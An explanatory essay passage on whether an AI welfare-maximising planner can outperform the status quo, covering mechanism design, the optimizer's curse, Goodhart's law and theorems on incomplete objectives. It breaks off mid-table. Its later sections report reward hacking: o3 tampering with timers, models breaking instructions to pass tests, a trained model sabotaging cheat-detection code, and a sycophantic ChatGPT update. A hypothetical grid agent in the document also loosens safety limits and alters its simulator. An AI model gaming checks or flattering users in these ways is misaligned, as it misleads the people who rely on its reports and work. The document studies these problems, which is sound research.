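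Hayek's argument is strongest against a system that gives every order itself. An optimiser can instead leave decisions to the people who know the circumstances and change only the rules they face. To set a toll on Pigou's narrow road, it needs to know how traffic affects travel times, but not why each driver is travelling. The donors in the cash trials didn't know what each family needed either. Hayek himself concluded that a central planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

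### Why people would exaggerate

People may also refuse to share what they know, or lie about it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that a planner has to discover what people want, give them reasons to report it truthfully and predict how they will respond to its policies. In their example, a school uses a model to decide which students should get extra help with an exam. When places are short, students compete to look suitable, and the school may select those who do this best.

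Suppose a village is considering a bridge. After paying their share of the building cost, Ana would gain 30 from the bridge and Ben 20, while Carla, whose ferry would lose its customers, would lose 40. The total gain is 10, measured in money rather than welfare. If the village adds up the gains and losses people report, Carla can claim a loss of 60 and stop the bridge. Ana can respond by claiming a gain of 100, and soon the village can't tell from the reports whether the bridge is worth building.

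In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a payment rule that removes the reason to lie. The village builds if the reported values add up to more than zero, and each person pays the amount by which their own report makes the others worse off. Without Ana's report, the total would be −20, so the village would not build, and Ben and Carla would neither gain nor lose. With her report, the village builds and Ben and Carla together lose 20, so Ana pays 20.

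| Person | Value of the bridge | Others' total without this person's report | Others' total with it | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +30 | 0 | −20 | 20 | +10 |
| Ben | +20 | 0 | −10 | 10 | +10 |
| Carla | −40 | +50 | +50 | 0 | −40 |
| Total | +10 | | | 30 | −20 |

Nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Ana's report helps decide whether the village builds the bridge, but if it does, she pays 20, a price that depends only on what Ben and Carla reported. If the bridge were worth only 15 to her, she could still get it by claiming 30, but she would pay 20 and end up 5 worse off. Carla could stop the bridge by claiming a loss of more than 50, but she would then pay 50 to avoid a loss of 40.

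The rule picks the option with the highest total value, but it also collects 30. If that money leaves the group, Ana, Ben and Carla end up with a combined −20, compared with 0 without the bridge.

Giving the money back to the villagers can make lying worthwhile again. If the village returned the 30 in equal shares, Carla would get 10. By claiming a loss of 49 instead of 40, she would raise Ana's payment to 29 and Ben's to 19 without stopping the bridge. The total would rise to 48, and her share to 16. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no rule can always choose the option with the highest total value, make honesty each person's best policy, and pay out exactly as much as it takes in.

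As a partial solution, the village could give the money to a neighbouring village that has no say in the decision. The neighbours would gain 30, so the total over both villages would be 10, the same as if everyone were honest without payments. In large groups, the payments are also often small compared with what is at stake, because one person's report seldom changes the decision.

Clarke's rule doesn't protect against people who lie together. If Ana and Ben each claimed 100, the village would build the bridge even if one of their reports were left out, so neither would pay anything. If the bridge were really worth only 5 to each of them, building it would lower the total by 30.

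The example shows that private information can cost more to obtain than the decision is worth. A planner that already knew the three values could still raise the total by 10, because it would build the bridge and collect nothing.

An AI system might learn the values without asking, for instance by watching how often people cross the river. But if Ana knows it is watching, she can cross more often than she needs to. Prediction removes the incentive problem only when people can't gain by changing the behaviour the system observes.

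### How much would a planner have to know?

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask how accurate a planner's knowledge must be for its decisions to be nearly the best possible. Their planner repeatedly observes the state of society and takes an action, such as setting a tax rate. A world model predicts the probability of each possible result, and a sample of people say how satisfied they would be with each one. The planner combines these answers into a single score. This score can be average welfare, which ranks outcomes the same way as W when the population is fixed.

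A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is

expected value of W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …

where W₁ is the score after the first action, W₂ the score after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later periods less weight. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy probably approximately aligned if, from any starting state, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its value is within ε of the best policy's value. Such a policy beats the default path whenever the default falls short of the best policy by more than ε.

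They prove that a policy of this kind exists, and that a computer could carry it out in a finite number of steps, if the world model satisfies

D < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8 · (range of individual welfare)²)

for every state and every action. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match exactly.

The condition is very strict. If welfare runs from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.95, a policy's value can range from 0 to 20. To come within 1 of the best policy, or 5% of that range, D must be below about 0.000000002. When the true chance of an event is 50%, the model's estimate can then be off by only about 0.003 percentage points. If γ is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the estimate must be 25 times more accurate to stay within 5% of the range.

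The computation is also infeasible. The policy in the proof simulates every action, samples many possible results, and repeats the process from each result. With a γ of 0.95, the formulas require it to look at least 158 periods ahead, even if the world model is perfect. The number of simulated futures would have more than 2,000 digits.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a planner that doesn't meet them might still do well. They cover the worst case, in which any state can follow any other and small errors build up. Real policies often have effects that are easier to predict. For example, a planner can know that clean water will reduce cholera without having a nearly perfect model of society.

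The proof also assumes that people's preferences never change, that they can judge a complete description of society, and that they answer truthfully, so it doesn't address Carla's reason to lie. The planner can't check exactly how accurate its world model is without already knowing the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such policies are unlikely to be a primary tool for making social decisions.

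They therefore propose a weaker standard, which they call safety. A filter blocks any action that might make some minimum level of future welfare unreachable, even under the best policy. It could work on the decisions of any AI system, including one that nobody understands. But with a poor world model, it would block nearly every action. Passing the filter also shows only that a good future is still possible, and the system might still choose a bad one.

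### What AI planners have done in simulations and games

Researchers have tested AI planners in artificial economies whose rules they know and which they can restart after a mistake. The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues introduced in 2020, learned to set taxes for a handful of simulated workers who gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. The workers learned by trial and error how to do well under the taxes, while the planner learned which taxes led to good results.

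The planner's score was productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. It scored about 16% higher than a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, one of the baselines. The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income, but the planner still scored higher. When people played a simplified version, the AI's taxes and Saez's formula produced a similar balance of equality and productivity. The planner's advantage over Saez's formula depended partly on how the simulated workers behaved.

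"Democratic AI", a 2022 project by Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, relied much more on human players. Players in groups of four received money, often in unequal amounts, and each chose how much to put into a common fund, which then grew. A rule set each player's share of the proceeds. The researchers trained simulated players to play and vote like real ones, and then trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes.

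New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they preferred. A majority of voters preferred the AI's rule to equal shares, to shares in proportion to each player's contribution, and to a rule that rewarded players for the fraction of their own money they had put in. The AI's rule also rewarded that fraction, but gave very little to anyone who contributed less than about half of what they had.

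This is evidence that an AI system can find a rule that people like better than familiar alternatives. But this system was designed to win votes, and a majority can prefer a rule that lowers total welfare.

A 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, by Koster and other colleagues, came closer to the question of W. Its planner tried to maximise the players' total return. In each round, the planner divided a common pool among the players, who could keep their share or give some back. Whatever they gave back grew and could be shared out in the next round, so the pool ran dry if too many players kept everything. The planner learned from simulated players and then managed the pool for real ones.

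The planner produced a larger and more equally shared total than the baseline rules. It gave more generously when the pool was full, and temporarily reduced the shares of players who gave nothing back. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that worked similarly but that they could explain to the players, who preferred it to the original. If people care about understanding the rules they live under, a planner that maximises only their payoffs leaves out something they value.

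Language models can now simulate both the planner and the population. In the *LLM Economist*, which Seth Karten and colleagues presented in 2025, up to 100 simulated workers with personalities based on American census data decided how much to work. Another language model proposed tax rates and revised them after seeing the results. Its rates produced higher total welfare than those from Saez's formula, and welfare was higher still when the simulated workers could vote at intervals. But a model also generated the workers' satisfaction, so the experiment measured how one program responds to another. More capable models might imitate people better, but confirming that would require a comparison with real people.

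Some simulations produce welfare gains that follow largely from their assumptions. Lalmohammed (2025), in *Welfare Modeling with AI as Economic Agents*, simulated 100 people and 500 AI agents and found that welfare rose before levelling off. The model assumes that people who approve an AI agent's work come to trust it more, that the agent becomes more reliable, and that both changes increase welfare. Lalmohammed did not test these assumptions against data from real people.

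### How would a firm that cared about welfare price AI?

A planner's aims can also affect ordinary business decisions. In *Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculated how a company should price an AI system that can replace human workers in a given job. They assumed that the company has no competitors and that the AI can do the job for half the cost of human labour.

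A monopolist normally charges well above cost. Suppose a service costs 10 to provide and sells for 13.20. A customer who values it at 12 won't buy it, although supplying it to her would create 2 of value. She would buy it at 11.50, but a lower price also means the AI replaces more human work and reduces wages in that job.

The table shows the markup (the percentage by which price exceeds cost) for companies with different aims. In these calculations, a company that cares about total welfare will give up one dollar of profit to create two dollars of value for the economy. Long-run results are after 100 years.

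| Aim | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | about 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | about 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | above the profit-only level, especially for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Profit, welfare and stable wages | from 33% for low-paid jobs to 15% for high-paid jobs | 20% |
| Welfare and stable wages, set by a social planner | from 7% for low-paid jobs to under 1% for high-paid jobs | 0% |

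The company that cares about total welfare charges less than half the normal markup at first, and the planner charges even less because it has no separate interest in profit. If the status quo is a profit-maximising monopoly, both could improve on it considerably. Lehr and Restrepo also found that the gain from cutting prices further is much smaller if several companies already compete.

Concern for the poor hardly changed the results, partly because low-paid workers often live in households that aren't poor. The average American cashier, for instance, lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households earn no wages at all.

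This finding depends on how much extra weight the poor receive. Lehr and Restrepo took their weights from the American tax system, where a dollar for the poorest households counts only about 1.6 times as much as a dollar for the richest. Weights based on the logarithmic pattern in the happiness surveys would favour the poor much more strongly. But when Lehr and Restrepo made the company's preference for poorer households ten times stronger, the markup on AI for the lowest-paid jobs rose by only about one percentage point.

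These results come from a model with numbers based on American data, and no company has tested them. The model ignores catastrophic risks from AI. It also leaves out the lasting fall in life satisfaction that German workers reported after losing their jobs. (Restrepo is a member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.)

### A higher total or a gain for everyone?

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that offer people a shortlist, as map applications do with routes. People don't always recognise what is best for them. In one example, Alice has three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second best for it. If the assistant shows her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly.

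An assistant that serves many people has to decide whose mistakes to prevent. Song and colleagues distinguish between maximising total welfare and achieving "uplift", which means that every type of user does better on average with the assistant than alone. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, serving the majority may maximise total welfare but leave the minority worse off than they would be alone.

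Suppose 100 people use a film service that can show only two films at a time. Fifty want film A, 49 want film B and one wants film C. Each person gets 10 units of welfare from their favourite and nothing from any other film. Each finds their favourite one time in ten when searching the whole catalogue alone, but always recognises it on a shortlist.

| Method | Each fan of A or B | The fan of C | W |
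|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone searches alone | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Always show A and B | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| Show A and B 88% of the time, A and C 6%, B and C 6% | 9.4 | 1.2 | 931.8 |

Always showing A and B gives the highest total, but the fan of C does worse than she would alone. Any fixed shortlist leaves somebody out. By varying the list at random, the service can make everyone better off on average, though the total is then about 6% below the highest possible. Song and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximises total welfare never needs randomness, but that in some cases an assistant can achieve uplift only by being partly random. In other cases uplift is impossible.

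The conflict arises because the service has no information about who is asking. If it could identify the fan of C, it could show her C and raise the total to 1,000. Better information would remove this trade-off but not the one in the bridge case, where Carla loses her ferry business even if everyone knows exactly what it is worth to her.

### From small games to whole societies

The games with human players are the best evidence so far that AI planners can help people, because the researchers compared the planner's rule with other rules and the players made real choices. But the games lasted minutes or hours, and the players knew how much money was at stake. They couldn't move abroad, form a political party or bribe whoever ran the system.

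In these games, the researchers also gave the planner its score. In the commons game, for example, it could add up everybody's earnings exactly. A government has no such score for W and would have to rely on the surveys and predictions, in which one person's small loss can look like another's large one.

A planner trained on past behaviour may also mispredict the effects of a new policy, because people adjust to it and patterns that held under the old policy may disappear. The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in 1976. The AI Economist allowed for some of this by letting its simulated workers learn as taxes changed, but they could respond only in ways the simulation permitted, whereas real taxpayers can hire accountants and lobby for exemptions.

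Even so, a rule that improves results in a small game may be worth trying in a village or a company. A randomised trial, in which some villages followed the system's advice and others kept their usual policies, would be much stronger evidence than another simulation. It would still miss effects that appear only when a whole country adopts the policy, such as changes in prices or the balance of political power.

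## What happens if the measure of welfare is slightly wrong?

Outside a game, a planner's score, S, would differ from total welfare, W, so the score could rise while people's lives got worse. The amount of damage depends on the kind of error.

### Errors that are only noise

Suppose an optimiser has the correct value for the status quo, which is 0.5. It also has 100 new options, each truly worth 0, and its estimate of each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so no single estimate is biased upwards. But the optimiser picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate will be about 2.5 on average. Switching therefore appears to gain about 2 but actually loses 0.5. The optimiser would keep the status quo only if all 100 estimates were below 0.5, and the chance of that is less than one in a million billion.

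The more plans an optimiser compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which the options are all truly worth zero, yet the highest estimate averages about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30. An optimiser that considers more plans without better data is therefore more likely to abandon a good status quo.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proposed a correction, which is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker already knows about options of that kind. Suppose the true values of new options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess for an option estimated at V is

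V · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The table applies this to the best of 100 options when σ is 1 and the status quo is worth 0.5.

| Spread of true values (τ) | Best estimate, on average | After the correction | Compared with the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | Worse by 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.56 | Better by 0.06 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | Better by 1.3 |

In the original example τ is 0, so every estimate shrinks to 0 and the optimiser keeps what it has. When new options differ in value, the corrected optimiser still acts, and it is cautious only to the extent that its information is poor.

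If every option is equally noisy, the correction shrinks all the estimates by the same factor and doesn't change their order. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes the curse as being too optimistic about the value of a choice, not necessarily choosing badly. Bad choices arise when some estimates are much more reliable than others, a condition that *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* also stresses. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is labelled 50, and its label is exact. The other nine have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, but each of those boxes holds only 45 coins.

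People know roughly what life is like under the status quo, but nobody has lived under the optimiser's new plan, so welfare under the plan is harder to estimate. Noise in the welfare measure is therefore a real threat to the comparison between the two, which is the one that matters most here, though there is a known remedy.

The remedy requires good estimates of τ and σ. A company that runs many similar experiments can learn how much their results usually vary. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a correction of this type reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and on real data at Meta, even when its statistical assumptions were badly wrong. A government considering an entirely new kind of economy would have far less evidence for estimating τ and σ.

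### How large can an error be before it matters?

Noise averages out over many options, but other errors don't. Suppose that S may be wrong in any pattern at all, but never by more than ε for any option. Let y be the option with the highest S and d the default path. Then

W(y) ≥ S(y) − ε ≥ S(d) − ε ≥ W(d) − 2ε

The optimiser can't fall more than 2ε below the default path or, by the same reasoning, below the best option. If the best option has a W of 15, the default path has a W of 10 and ε is 1, the optimiser will reach at least 13.

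A measure that is slightly wrong everywhere is nearly harmless when there is much to gain. The sceptic's argument depends on a measure that is accurate for the lives and policies people have checked but badly wrong for some that they haven't. Such a measure is easy to build by accident, because people can check only a tiny part of the feasible set, while an optimiser searches all of it.

### Goodhart's law

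The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways the law can operate, and each could affect a planner that tried to raise people's scores in happiness surveys.

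In regressional Goodhart, the top options score highest partly through luck, as in the example of the 100 worthless options. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Happy towns may have more cafés because cheerful people go out more, and if so, opening cafés in an unhappy town would do little to make it happier. A randomised trial can reveal this error before anyone relies on the measure.

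Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. People who spend more time with friends tend to be happier, but few spend every waking hour with them, so the data can't show whether that would be pleasant. Adversarial Goodhart involves someone who benefits from the gap between the proxy and the goal. If a district's budget depended on its happiness score, officials could coach residents on how to answer the survey.

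More data of the usual kind would help little with an extreme option, because nobody has tried it. A very capable optimiser also has more such options than a government does.

### Maximising happiness by stimulating the brain

Direct brain stimulation is the standard example of an extreme option. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into parts of their brains. A system designed to maximise human pleasure might use a refined version of this on people if it took fewer resources than improving their health, work or friendships.

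Suppose a good life requires pleasure and other goods, such as friendship and knowledge, and a life's welfare is the sum of the two, but the system's designers score only pleasure.

| Plan | Pleasure (the score) | Other goods | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default path | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Better health care | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Constant stimulation | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The optimiser chooses constant stimulation, which raises its score from 4 to 10 but lowers each person's welfare from 12 to 10. If stimulation were impossible, it would provide better health care, and maximising the same faulty score would improve welfare.

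Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that the measure of welfare could be wrong in either direction. If welfare consists of several goods, a future full of blissful "happiness machines" without autonomy or growth might lose almost everything of value. A hedonist, who thinks only experience counts, would see nothing wrong with that future. If the hedonist is right, a civilisation that devoted its resources to art, friendship and achievement might be wasting most of them.

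Even if welfare consists only of pleasure, a system could measure it wrongly. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that some of the brain stimulation that animals and patients eagerly seek produces craving but little pleasure. A system that inferred pleasure from how hard people tried to repeat an experience could therefore maximise craving instead.

The example also depends on how much pleasure stimulation can provide. If the level were 20 instead of 10, the result would be better than the default path, even with every other good gone. Anyone who still objects must hold that no amount of pleasure makes up for losing the other goods, which is a stronger claim than that those goods also matter.

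Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the main theories of wellbeing give fairly similar advice about how to help people today, since money, education and health tend to improve wellbeing according to all of them. Designers could therefore adopt the wrong theory, test it on every current policy and find no problem. The theories give very different advice only when a system can redesign minds or lives.

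### Does human value have a short description?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any simple objective would go wrong in this way, because people care about many things. Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports his argument with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty and friendship. It argues that nobody could write the list as a page of computer code. Many of the terms need long definitions to distinguish the valuable thing from a worthless imitation, such as friendship from the company of a machine that flatters everyone. *Complexity of value* concedes that nobody can prove the claim without first settling what makes things valuable.

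Yudkowsky compares an objective with one part missing to a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the intended person. On this view, a badly specified objective would probably lead to what LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* calls "a dull, boring loss", rather than to an evil world.

Value can have many parts without being fragile. Suppose a life contains 20 goods, each at a level of 1, and an optimiser destroys one of them. If the value of the life is the sum of the goods, it falls to 19, and a small improvement in the others would make up for the loss. If it is their product, it falls to zero. Yudkowsky's telephone number is more like a product, but many of the goods in ordinary lives seem closer to a sum. People who can't appreciate music can still have excellent lives, though this is harder to believe of people with no freedom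 or no relationships.

### What happens to the goods that the score leaves out

An optimiser with an incomplete objective can destroy the goods its objective omits, even if the objective doesn't penalise them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person whose utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources. A robot is scored on only some of these attributes, and its score rises with each of them.

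In their example, a platform recommends videos and articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the shared resources than the last. Wellbeing and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement.

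Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and wellbeing at 6 each, which leaves some resources unused. The table shows one route the robot could take.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Equal levels | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
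| Finished | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score rises at every stage, but utility climbs to 20 and then falls below its starting value. In the last step, the robot trades all the remaining diversity and wellbeing, 2 units in total, for an extra 0.14 of revenue and engagement. While any of an omitted attribute remains, the robot can use the resources that support it to slightly increase an attribute in the score. So if the robot's search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

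Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. Roughly, suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes it bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then completely optimising any incomplete score of this kind will push utility below any given level, regardless of the starting point or which attributes the designers include.

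The theorem's conclusion depends on each of its conditions. If something prevented diversity and wellbeing from falling below 2, the robot would finish with a utility of about 17.6, which is better than the start. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on resources. If the robot could raise that limit from 100 to 400, utility would end at 28.3 even with no diversity or wellbeing left. Where goods support each other instead of competing, as clean water supports both health and schooling, an optimiser that measures only one may improve the others. The theorem covers the case where none of these things happens and the robot never stops.

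The result changes if people can update the objective. In the example, each person gains most from whichever attribute is scarcest. The designers could begin by scoring revenue and engagement, then stop or change the score when all four attributes reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates like this can guarantee steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot could also hold the omitted attributes constant during each step, the process would reach the best possible state, which here has a utility of 20.

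The arrangement requires people to notice the decline, know what they value and keep the power to intervene. It would fail if the robot could hide falling wellbeing or stop its designers from changing the score. Unless the robot is assumed to waste nothing, the only safe instruction in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

### How much would designers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about human preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe. The baseline is the performance of a system that knows nothing about the world or what people want, such as a robot with an untrained control program, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might instead make the world unlivable. The paper's theorem concerns a system that optimises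 a fixed score and still performs above a chosen safety threshold.

One illustration of the danger is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Engineers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but they would also have to anticipate every other trick.

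Under the theorem's conditions, a safe score must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and what an agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated goal.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is 1, and that optimising an unrelated goal would achieve about 0.01, allowing for its variability. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes, which is less than a film can take up. But if each outcome is a complete history of everything that will happen, p could be so much smaller that the requirement would be impossible to meet.

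Marklund and colleagues suggest that the grid agent might need terabytes of information to describe one outcome, and that it might need descriptions of millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices can't be achieved. The terabyte figure applies only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare. If one in a hundred outcomes were acceptable, identifying one would take fewer than seven bits.

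The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This isn't true of human values, since someone who knows that a power cut is bad for one hospital can infer that it would be bad for the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, where people can generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. They argue that this would help little if the outcomes in a group were all attainable in the same circumstances. But if a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a large and valuable group, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

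The model is therefore a precise account of how a system that is good at maximising a faulty score can be more dangerous than inaction. Whether this applies to real objectives depends on how much people's judgements generalise, which the theorem does not establish.

### Falling short of the best and falling below the present

Yudkowsky's claim that slightly wrong values would lead to a nearly worthless future is known as value fragility. Carlsmith, who also applied the idea to differences between human beings, thinks that whether it holds depends heavily on how intense the optimisation is, because similar values tend to lead to similar actions until someone can search for extreme outcomes.

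Carlsmith also suspects that the paperclip maximiser makes the claim look stronger than it is. Its goal is very different from human values, and it can always use more resources. A system that could achieve 99% of its goal with a small share of the world's resources would have much less reason to take the rest. Carlsmith contrasts the paperclip maximiser with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard that AI would have to optimise before its behaviour became terrible. He leaves open how much optimisation is enough, and whether real systems would optimise that hard.

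*No Easy Eutopia* instead judges a future by how close it comes to the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of that best future. They imagine a hundred billion people who are free, healthy and wonderfully happy, in a world without war or environmental destruction. They argue even this future could fall far short. Its inhabitants might mistreat digital minds, settle too few planets or misunderstand wellbeing, and they might never notice.

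"No Easy Eutopia" suggests that the value of the future may be the product of many factors. With ten equally important factors, a future that reached 80% of the ideal on each would have only about 11% of the highest possible value. Most futures would then fall far short of the best even if nothing went obviously wrong.

But a world that reached 50% on each factor would have only 0.1% of the highest value, so moving from 50% to 80% on each would make the world about 110 times better. A world could therefore miss most of what is possible and still be far better than today's. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures far from the best would be wonderful in absolute terms. They also describe today's world as a moral catastrophe, which implies that it could be improved.

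Forethought's *Better Futures* illustrates the same point with hypothetical numbers. It supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that a surviving future would be 10% as good as it could be. Removing the risk to survival would then add 2% of the best future's value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%. The argument compares the size of the potential gains.

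The sceptic has to show that an optimiser with a slightly wrong measure would do worse than the default path. In the product model, this can happen in one kind of case, when the optimiser eliminates something essential. If it raised nine factors to 100% but reduced the tenth to zero, the product would be zero, which is below the 0.1% it started from. So the sceptic has to show that the optimiser would eliminate something essential, and a long list of ways to miss perfection doesn't show that.

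### Milder optimisation and learned objectives

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result that favours the optimist. They consider a system that balances its score against a penalty for departing from harmless default behaviour:

λ · (expected score) − (distance from default behaviour)

The larger λ is, the harder the system optimises. If some of the default behaviours would turn out better than others, some combination of a score and a λ above zero will make the system do better than the baseline, however little information the designers can supply. The proof doesn't show how to find that combination.

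An older experiment shows the same rise and fall. In 2022, when the leading language models were much less capable, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models to imitate the judgements of a larger model that stood in for human preferences. They then generated many answers to a question and kept the one that the imitation scored highest. True quality followed a curve of the form

improvement = d · (α − β · d)

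where d measures how far the selected answers had moved from typical ones, and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. Improvement peaks at a d of α/(2β) and returns to zero at α/β. On this curve, designers would have to go twice as far as the ideal stopping point before they did worse than the original model. Larger imitation models trained on more data allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Designs that limit optimisation raise the separate question of whether anybody can guarantee an improvement.

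Designers no longer have to write down everything they value. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky recommended that a system learn human values in detail instead of following a simple formula. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and on people's judgements of the models' answers. Such a model can explain why someone who asks for more happiness does not want electrodes in everybody's brain. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that this was evidence against the fear that people would be unable to specify what they value.

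Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a highly intelligent machine to understand human values. Their concern was whether it would act on them. Barnett's argument still removes one obstacle, since designers can use a model's understanding of human values as part of the score. But a learned score is also a proxy, and Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies if the designers fix the score in advance. A model that judges familiar cases well may misjudge unfamiliar ones that an optimiser finds by searching for high scores.

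### Reward hacking in recent AI systems

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. In the classic example, from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets, repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

Unlike that program, which had no concept of a race, more recent systems can often recognise that they are cheating. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that when it asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, o3 sometimes tampered with the timer or found the answer that the scoring code had already computed. The model cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could read the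 scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it consistently answered no.

The o3 result supports Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding what people want and acting on it. The difference between the two rates also shows that the problem depends heavily on the situation. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini found something similar when they gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the tests in one version. Hiding the tests or giving stricter instructions greatly reduced the cheating.

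More capable models still have this problem. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust. A system that maximises welfare could create the same difficulty on a larger scale, because people would have to decide which of its gains were real before they could tell how much it had improved their lives.

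Hacking may also spread beyond the tasks where a model learns it. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming environments that Anthropic had used for earlier models. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The researchers deliberately made the set-up vulnerable, so the result is evidence that the problem can spread, but not that it usually does.

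These experiments concern programming tests, where a fake solution usually loses the user some time and money. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is closer to the question of welfare. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Early comparisons suggested that people liked the new version, but it flattered them, endorsed poor decisions and encouraged their anger. OpenAI later explained that the new signal had helped weaken another signal that had kept flattery in check.

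OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after users complained. Users could see the flattery, and the company could restore the earlier version. An optimiser that had reshaped an economy, or people's standards for judging it, would be much harder to correct in this way.

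## Whose welfare counts, and may the optimiser change who exists?

An optimiser with a perfect measure of every person's welfare would still need to know whom to count. In most of the examples so far, the same people exist whatever the optimiser does. A system that could influence births and deaths could also raise W by adding people, so total human welfare could rise without anyone already alive gaining.

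Suppose ten people live in world A, and the optimiser can turn it into B or C. Each welfare level covers the rest of a person's life.

| World | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
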